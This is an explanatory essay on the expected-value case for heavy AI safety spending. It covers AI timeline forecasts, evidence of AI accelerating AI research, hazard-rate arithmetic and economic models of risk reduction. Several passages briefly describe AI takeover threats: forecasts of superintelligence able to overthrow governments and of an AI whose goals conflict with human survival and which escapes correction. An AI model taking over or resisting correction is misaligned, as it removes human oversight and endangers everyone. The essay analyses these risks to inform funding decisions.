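# AI timelines and the expected-value case for heavy spending on AI safety

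## The argument in outline, and the terms it uses

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The expected-value case for heavy spending on AI safety has two branches. If AI could soon threaten humanity's survival, donors and governments should fund safety quickly, above all by hiring able people. If the threat is further off, the spending is still worthwhile because the problem is important, work on it can succeed, and few people are doing it. The argument is associated with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out where money and effort do the most good.

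Greg Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, gave both branches of the argument in one line of a proposal that dates from 2021 and 2022: the threat is probably near, and even if it is not, the problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness could make the plan worth its cost. This line combines claims about dates, what money can do, how much a smaller risk matters, and hiring, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

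### The terms

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if the population stayed at eight billion. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts with a definition based on extinction alone and finds it both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and the catastrophe is dying out early. It is too narrow because it leaves out a nuclear war after which the survivors live at subsistence level for good, a permanent tyranny, and a climate in which Earth can support far fewer people. Older definitions cover such cases by referring to potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares the best-known ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2002,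 described an outcome that would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The broader definition is hard to apply because people living a year after a takeover could not be sure that it was permanent. Greaves therefore leans towards measuring the loss by what one could expect at the time, without claiming a proof. How bad extinction would be depends on one's ethics. The loss is enormous if one adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. It is less clear how bad extinction would be for someone who cares only about effects on particular people, though Greaves points out that such a person would probably still count a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe.

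*AI safety work* takes three main forms, and *Loss of control*, a 2025 guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives examples of each. Technical researchers try to build systems that stay under human control or to understand existing ones, for example by studying the inside of a neural network to find out how it reaches its decisions. Evaluators test whether a model does anything dangerous in an artificial setting. People in policy work on rules, such as liability laws that make developers pay for the harm their models cause. All three are *direct work*. *Talent spending* is money spent on recruiting, paying or training the people who do it.

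*Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

In an example from *Expected value*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, a charity certain to prevent 10 deaths is exactly as good as one with a 1% chance of preventing 1,000, since 1% of 1,000 is 10.

Dam engineers use the same calculation. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) describe how the agency, which is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western states, calculates an "annualized life loss" for each site. Its staff list the ways the dam could fail, multiply the yearly probability of each failure by the number of people it would kill, and add the results. Suppose a dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of eroding from within and killing 50 people, and a 1-in-100,000 chance of overflowing in a flood and killing 200. Its annualized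 life loss is 0.005 + 0.002, or 0.007 lives a year.

One argument for valuing a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people as much as saving 10 for certain is that, over many independent gambles, the average result converges on the expected value. This argument applies to some degree to an agency with 360 dams, but not to human extinction, which can happen at most once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists another kind of argument, the representation theorem. This is a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise expected utility, where utility measures how strongly that person prefers an outcome. The theorem covers one-off gambles, but people can set their own utilities, so it does not require anyone to count saving 1,000 lives as exactly a hundred times as good as saving 10.

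80,000 Hours' *Expected value* presents expected value as an ideal but warns against always calculating it in practice, because a wrong model or a missing factor can make an estimate far too optimistic. This warning is especially relevant to the case for AI safety spending, in which the stakes are enormous and the probabilities are guesses. If a grant reduces the risk by a hundredth of the estimated amount, its expected value is also a hundredth of the estimate, however large the stakes.

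*Marginal value* is the good done by the next dollar or researcher, as opposed to the average one. *Diminishing returns* set in when each further dollar does less good than the one before. Jeff Kaufman's December 2025 post *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* gives an example of both, in which the same $100,000 would raise funding by 9% in one year but only 1% in the next, when employees of the AI company Anthropic might have begun to give away their wealth. If the good done grows with the logarithm of total funding, so that every doubling adds the same amount of good, the earlier gift does nearly nine times as much good as the later one (ln 1.09 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 8.7).

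Because returns diminish, the Bureau of Reclamation regards further spending on a dam as generally uneconomic once the dam's chance of failing falls to about one in a million a year. Without that cut-off, such dams would compete for money with far more dangerous ones.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has six premises.

1. AI may soon pose an existential threat.
2. Extra spending on AI safety lowers the risk.
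3. The reduction in risk is worth more than it costs.
4. A near threat makes delay costly.
5. If the threat is distant, importance, tractability and neglectedness still justify the spending.
6. Able people are the thing to buy.

Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, thinks a 1% chance of the threat is enough for premise 1 to carry weight. On this view, reasonable people must allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within five years, nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it, and a risk of that size warrants urgent investigation and precaution. A footnote leaves open what form the response should take. This is a large gap, because the 1% measures the danger but not how much another dollar would reduce it. One reader replied that even if the 1% were right, the problem would be a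 poor target, because AI companies, universities and some governments already take it seriously and nobody can do useful research on a technology that does not exist yet.

So the argument depends on premise 2, that extra spending lowers the risk, and this must be true of the marginal dollar. Extra spending might have no effect. 80,000 Hours, which is itself optimistic, acknowledges that some people think it virtually impossible to reduce the risk without stopping all AI development. Spending can also do harm, and Colbourn sees a significant danger that a safety programme ends up speeding the development of more powerful AI. Placing a high value on humanity's future doesn't help the argument in either case, because the expected benefit is zero if spending has no effect, and the expected harm grows with the stakes if spending raises the risk.

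The claim in premise 3, that the reduction is worth more than it costs, has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that the benefit exceeds the money spent. The strong reading is that the benefit also exceeds what the same money would achieve elsewhere, such as in malaria prevention. The weak reading may be enough for a government applying a cost-benefit test to a programme, but a donor with a fixed sum to give away needs the strong one.

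Delay is harmful (premise 4) when the danger could arrive before the delayed money takes effect. One reason to expect this, according to EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker that launched a fund for AI projects in 2026, is that organizations take time to build, so small early grants have to come before the large later ones. But a threat can also be too near for spending to help. Colbourn published the proposal in March 2023, after the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with a note that a plan of this kind was probably too late to be the best option and that a worldwide moratorium was more urgent.

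Premise 5 covers the case where AI timelines are long. Colbourn argues that AI may still be the most important problem of the century, which would justify putting the best minds to work on it. This argument relies on importance alone. But a problem's importance is no reason to add money if nobody can make progress on it or if plenty of people already work on it, so the premise needs all three factors.

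Both branches of the argument support spending a lot on AI safety eventually, but only the branch in which the threat is near supports spending it quickly. Anyone arguing for fast spending therefore also has to show that the threat is likely enough to be near.

### How much, how fast and on whom

The premises might support three conclusions: spend a lot in total, spend it soon, and spend it on talent. People often argue for these together, but spending a lot in total can be right even if spending it soon is wrong. A dam that may fail at an unknown date illustrates the difference.

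Suppose the dam would kill 1,000 people if it broke, and that its *hazard rate*, the chance that it fails in a given year if it has not failed yet, is 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is one life a year. Over 50 years, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, and the expected loss is 49 lives. US agencies use roughly $10 million a life when they value a small cut in the risk of death. At that value, a repair that removes the danger for those 50 years is worth about $490 million, so the town should pay for it if it costs $100 million.

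Now suppose that a year of surveying would show the engineers where the weak rock is and cut the bill to $80 million. Waiting adds one expected death, valued at $10 million, and saves $20 million, so by this reckoning the town should wait a year before making the repair. If the hazard rate is 1 in 100 instead, waiting adds ten expected deaths, valued at $100 million, and still saves only $20 million, so the town should start at once. The repair is worth making in both cases, but whether to start now depends on how the danger in the coming year compares with what the town gains by waiting.

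Dam regulators treat these questions separately. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) distinguish priority from urgency, though the two should be compatible. The commission sorts dams into five classes of urgency. In one class, dams give some cause for concern but don't pressingly need action, and their owners are expected to consider whether work can wait until after the next inspection report. At the Bureau of Reclamation, staff first build the case for or against action and generally assign the urgency rating last.

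Large donors face the same choice. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence* replies to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who wants them to invest now and give most of their money away during an "intelligence explosion", a burst of extremely rapid AI progress. In a draft, MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. The reply agrees that the money should be given away eventually, but puts the figure by that date at 30 to 50%.

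Whom to pay is a separate question, because hiring more brilliant researchers helps little if the field is short of something else. AI safety does seem to be short of people, especially founders. According to EA Funds, the field has many programs for finding and training individuals but too few organizations for them to work in, and good founders are hard to find. Coefficient Giving is a large funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* reports that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. EA Funds was raising money when it wrote this and Coefficient Giving was looking for applicants, so neither is a neutral source. Even if both are right, a shortage of founders would justify funding founders, but it would not show that very high salaries for star researchers would fill the gap.

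The dam example makes the hazard rate for AI look easier to estimate than it is. The Bureau of Reclamation bases its death rates on roughly 60 past floods and dam failures over a century, and its inspectors can examine the structure. There is no such record for existential catastrophes from AI, so the hazard rate has to come from forecasts. It is also unlikely to be constant, since weak systems pose little danger of this kind and stronger ones may pose a great deal.

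## How soon AI could become an existential threat

Forecasters disagree about when AI could threaten humanity's survival, partly because they are forecasting different events. For example, someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 may agree with someone who expects a catastrophe in 2035.

### Which date a forecast is about

The most familiar milestone is human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. A narrower one is the full automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, calls an AI that can do this a Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best human team with no AI. The update also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating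 AI, which would beat the top human experts at virtually every task. Automated research matters to forecasters because it may lead to superintelligence soon afterwards. AI that does research can build better AI, which then does research even faster, a process called recursive self-improvement.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until AI is visibly in charge, the time until everyone is dead, and the time until the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

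The point of no return matters most in deciding when to spend. A grant that produces results after that point achieves nothing, even if the catastrophe itself is years away. Grants also take time to work, so the deadline for making them is earlier. If the point of no return is January 2029 and a new research group needs two years to recruit staff and produce something useful, the deadline for funding it is January 2027. A campaign for a law that could pass in six months could be funded as late as mid-2028.

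Few people forecast when AI could become an existential threat, and it is unclear how anyone could check such a forecast. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities but not whether humanity can still change course, an ability Mowshowitz expects to fade gradually. The date also depends on what people do in the meantime. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) comes closest to naming one. Jurkovic considers futures in which the leading company fails to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In a substantial share of these futures, Jurkovic thinks, avoiding catastrophe requires a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months of November 2026. Mowshowitz thinks humanity could realistically pass the point of no return in 2027, but probably won't.

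### Forecasts from late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance to "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026), but he defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity. Legg's Minimal AGI could arrive years before a system that passes this test.

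In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Jurkovic puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. The AI Futures Project and Jurkovic forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

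Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, comes nearest to forecasting the threat itself. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated a 1-in-3 chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also told the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (*"Sock puppets"*, Forbes Australia, November 2026). The interview estimate is about AI's capabilities, while the lecture claim is about the risk that it actually takes over.

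Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has longer timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarizes Erdil's estimate as a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion before 2029 yields AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil himself said 10 to 20% over the next three years, and his median for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, on the other side of the debate, put the chance of an explosion above 50%.

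Larger groups tend to give later dates. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members when, if ever before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Most expect this to happen, and *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives their median date as 2050. This milestone is demanding because agreement could come well after the technology. In February 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In May, an aggregate of several forecasting and betting sites had a median of 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043. Both forecasts predate the evidence that led many forecasters to revise their estimates in November.

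### The evidence behind the recent shift

That evidence came mainly from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on an index that combines many test scores into a single measure of ability. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

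Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the research labour, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve only the algorithms, so they must do so two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast on the same computing power takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

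If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But in the same calculation, a shortage of computing power holds research back so much that ten times the labour produces only twice the progress. For progress to keep accelerating, AI labour has to grow fast enough to more than offset both that shortage and the dwindling supply of easy ideas.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In the most aggressive of their model's forecasts less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was below 4%. Their simple extrapolations now put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

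More evidence came from OpenAI, which published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

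Both findings have weaknesses. Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. The sudden fall in loss may also reflect catching up after a delay. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that explains the fall, there is no reason to expect loss to keep falling at the same rate.

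The Anthropic estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

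In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now includes a reply to METR, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) proposes a different cause for the speed-up. The writer observes that OpenAI's pace of progress also doubled once, in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. Nobody credited AI assistance for that jump, because coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may be the same gain arriving later. If a new training method caused the doubling, Anthropic's pace should hold roughly steady in 2027, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the pace should keep rising.

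Faster progress does not mean existing models are already an existential threat. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The case for a longer wait

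Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and data could keep finding ways to use them better, each improvement speeding up the next, until ten years of progress fit into about six months. In their debate hosted by Patel, Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this a high probability. The numbers in the METR report are consistent with his view, because a doubled pace shows that the feedback exists but not that it would continue through the many further rounds of improvement an explosion requires.

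Others doubt that faster research leads to general superintelligence at all. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large models within a few years. This would make experiments much easier to run, but Lambert does not expect it to make the models dramatically different in nature.

Patel's reply draws on mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Critics point out that it did so without posing deep new questions or founding new fields. Patel grants this but argues that AI companies hardly need either, because they want to know which training recipe produces a better model and can find out by trying them. In a later piece, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also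 concedes that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their use in ordinary jobs.

So AI could transform AI research well before it can do most other work. The delay in wider automation is less reassuring if an AI could be dangerous without being able to do that other work. Christiano argued in the interview with Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans little chance of controlling it. If so, the threat could come long before full automation of the economy, Erdil's milestone for 2040.

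### How past forecasts have done

Most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

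Some forecasts of AI progress soon looked too conservative. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. At the time, the best AI could do so on tasks of about five hours. By early March, a new model had reached about twelve hours, though with a huge margin of error, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative.

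Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Elon Musk said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away. Forecasts can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people within 23 years when asked about tasks, but within 92 years when asked about occupations.

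Individual forecasters also change their estimates a great deal. Jurkovic's median for AGI was 2027 in the original version of *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, moved to the end of 2029 in February 2026, and moved back to around the end of 2027 by November. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after a single quarter. Because these medians can move by a year or two within months, they are a poor basis for a plan that works only if they are right.

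The November 2026 forecasts are also not independent of one another. Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project both say the METR report is the main reason they changed their views, and Patel cites it too. If nostalgebraist is right about what caused Anthropic's speed-up, all of them have changed their forecasts too much for the same reason.

### From a median to a yearly hazard rate

A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened. To compare it with the yearly risk of a dam failure, one has to convert it into a hazard rate. If the chance of arrival is the same in every year, *h*, then the chance that the event has still not happened after *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. At the median this chance is one half, so

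h = 1 − 0.5^(1/T)

As of December 2026, a median of early 2028 is about 15 months away, so *T* = 1.25 and the hazard rate is 43% a year. A median of mid-2040 is 13.5 years away, which gives a hazard rate of 5% a year.

| Median | Whose forecast, and of what | Hazard rate per year | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | Jurkovic, superintelligence | 43% | 81% | over 99% |
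| Mid-2040 | Erdil, full automation | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| End of 2050 | Expert panel, agreement that AGI exists | 2.8% | 8% | 25% |

These hazard rates are for milestones, and the rate for catastrophe is lower. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano gives a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Multiplying that by a 43% hazard rate for superintelligence would give a hazard rate for disaster of about 21% a year.

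A constant rate is too simple. A rate of 43% a year implies a 4.5% chance of superintelligence within the next month, which hardly anyone whose median forecast is early 2028 would accept. On most accounts, automated research has to come first, so the rate should start low and climb. It would fall if governments or companies slowed development.

A forecaster's hazard rate can fall even if nobody intervenes, because each year without superintelligence makes a fast rate less credible. Suppose someone thinks the fast 43% rate and the slow 5% rate are equally likely to be the true one. Their hazard rate for the first year is the average, 24%. If superintelligence still hasn't arrived, it drops to 15% by the third year and 8% by the sixth.

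The same example shows why a median is not enough. The combined forecast has a median in the spring of 2030, yet it gives a 39% chance of superintelligence within two years and a 30% chance that it takes more than ten. A donor who planned around 2030 would be poorly prepared in either case. Mowshowitz similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. A fund that bases its spending rate on the hazard rate therefore needs the hazard rate for each year.

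### The "crunch time" rule

In a proposal to hire the world's most capable people, Colbourn considers the threat near, or at "crunch time", when the chance of AGI in less than ten years is more than 10%.

The threshold of a 10% chance within ten years is very easy to meet. At a constant hazard rate, it requires only a 1.05% chance a year, which puts the median 66 years away, in 2092. Erdil, with a median of 2040, gives at least a 10% chance to something beyond AGI within three years. The expert panel's median of 2050 implies a 25% chance within ten years at a constant rate, and still 11% if the hazard starts at zero and rises linearly. Someone with that median would give less than 10% only if they expected the danger to be concentrated much later. Because both Erdil and Kokotajlo meet the threshold, it doesn't help a donor decide whether to spend a fund in two years or in fifteen.

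Colbourn (2026) has since argued for a stricter deadline in *AI Risk timelines*, saying that a treaty banning superintelligence should be in place by the date when AGI has a 10% chance of existing, instead of the median date. In January 2026, Colbourn put that 10% date in the same year. A participant in the discussion *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* rejected the figure, and another replied that aggregated forecasts supported it. The year has almost ended without general agreement that AGI exists, but that does little to settle the dispute, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. Planning for an early date makes sense when being late is much worse than being early, but this doesn't establish that 10% is the right threshold.

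Colbourn's stated reason for the 10% is "given the stakes", but Chappell appeals to the same stakes and treats 1% as enough. The stakes alone don't determine the threshold, which also depends on how much waiting would save. In the dam example, a year's delay saved $20 million and risked 1,000 lives valued at $10 million each, so the town should start at once if the hazard rate is above 0.2% a year. If waiting had saved $200 million, the threshold would have been 2%. Setting a threshold for AI requires estimates of what delay would save, what it would put at risk, and how much of the danger the spending would remove.

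## What reducing the risk is worth

Governments already put a price on small cuts in the risk of death when they decide whether to strengthen a dam or clean up the air. The same method gives a first estimate of what a lower risk of extinction is worth:

benefit = people at risk × value of a statistical life × reduction in risk

The *value of a statistical life* is that price, about $10 million per life in the United States. Suppose a programme lowers the chance that all 340 million Americans die by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. It saves 34,000 lives in expectation, and the benefit is

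340 million × $10 million × 0.0001 = $340 billion

The $10 million comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Researchers can ask people directly, or look at what they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* If each person would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 people would together pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death among them.

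The formula also gives the reduction in risk at which a programme breaks even. A programme that costs $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 3.4 million, and one that costs $100 billion breaks even at 1 in 34,000, or 0.003 percentage points. These reductions are small, and they would be smaller still if the calculation counted people abroad and people not yet born. But the formula is not evidence that the money would achieve them.

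### Jones's estimate

The best-known attempt to turn this kind of calculation into a budget is the economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which starts by comparing the risk from AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones admits that the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with two colleagues, he estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

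If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. People can rationally pay more than a year's income to avoid this risk because they could lose the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years or more.

That is the price of removing the risk completely. To find out how much to spend, one also has to know how much risk the money removes, so Jones builds a model. People live through a period of *T* years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. During that time they divide their income between consumption and safety. If they spend *x* on safety, the remaining risk is

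δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove at most, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. The exponential term means that each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before.

In the baseline, the initial risk is 1%, the danger is ten years away, and spending could remove at most half of the risk. Spending a full year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones says in a later presentation. The baseline value of a life is $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and future generations get no weight. Jones has no data on how effective the spending would be, so he tries a range of values.

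| Scenario in Jones's model | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
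| Danger in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

More effective spending can justify a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because the work is done sooner.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including an initial risk between 0 and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best level was at least 1% in 86.5% of the runs.

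The basic formula shows that these shares are too high. In the baseline, people spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 a person in total. This lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The spending is about four times that value, and it is more than the $100,000 that Jones says people would pay to remove the whole 1% risk.

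The discrepancy arises because the equations count ten years' worth of risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption. If the cost is counted in all ten years, the baseline inputs justify no spending, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The simulations use the same equations, so they don't show that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

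Even with the correction, AI safety may be a good investment, because the result depends just as heavily on the guess about effectiveness. In the baseline, it takes a year's GDP, around $29 trillion, to remove a quarter of the risk. At that rate, the first $100 billion would lower the risk by about 0.001 percentage points, less than half the reduction needed to break even. If the first $100 billion were ten times as effective, the benefit would be about $400 billion. Early spending could well be that effective, since the cheapest and most useful work normally comes first. Jones considers $100 billion a year easy to justify. He may well be right, but only if early spending works much better than his baseline assumes.

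### How the time horizon enters

Suppose removing the whole risk is worth 100% of a year's GDP. Jones spreads the payment over the time until the danger arrives, which comes to 5% of GDP a year over twenty years, 10% over ten, and 50% over two. This seems to support very fast spending if the threat is near.

Diminishing returns keep the justified rate well below these figures. Suppose spending 10% of GDP removes half of the risk, another 10% removes half of what is left, and so on. The first step is worth 50% of GDP, the second 25%, and the third 12.5%. The fourth is worth 6.25%, less than the 10% it costs, so society should stop after three steps, having spent 30% of GDP. Spread over two years, this is 15% a year instead of 50%, and over twenty years it is 1.5% instead of 5%.

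Each dollar spent also does more harm when the spending rate is very high. Jones assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, so it is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much as usual. Spreading the same total cost over more years therefore does less harm.

A short horizon may also make the money less effective, because researchers need time to train and experiments have to be done in sequence. If each step then removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk, the first step would be worth 5% of GDP and cost 10%, so society should not take even that one. A nearer threat therefore raises the yearly rate only if the money can still reduce the risk in the time available. Jones's figures rise from 10.2% a year with a twenty-year horizon to 16.9% with a five-year horizon, whereas dividing the same total over five years instead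 of twenty would quadruple the rate. Part of that difference comes from how his equations count the cost.

### How much consumption people would give up

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what share of its consumption humanity would give up, every year for ever, to be certain of avoiding an AI whose goals conflict with human survival. They imagine a planner who acts on behalf of humanity in a fully automated economy run by AI. The AI may have such goals from the start or develop them later, when people can no longer correct it.

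With a 3% discount rate and an economy that grows by 30% a year, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At the same rates, the planner would still give up about 25% of consumption if the risk were much lower, with a 1% chance of extinction when AI takes over and a further 1% chance fifty years later. For this lower risk, the share was at least 10% with every combination of growth and discount rates tested.

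Growiec and Prettner describe this last case as consistent with the views of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the risk below 0.01%. But two chances of 1% come to almost 2%, about 200 times LeCun's figure. The figures differ because the 2% applies only once AI has taken over, which is very unlikely in their own illustration of LeCun's view. The result therefore shows that a 2% risk would justify a large sacrifice, but it provides little evidence about whether a 0.01% risk would.

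The value of reducing the risk also depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner calculate that if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner would build the AI for the sake of faster growth even with a 45% chance of immediate extinction. With the faster-diminishing returns that they consider realistic, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% chance.

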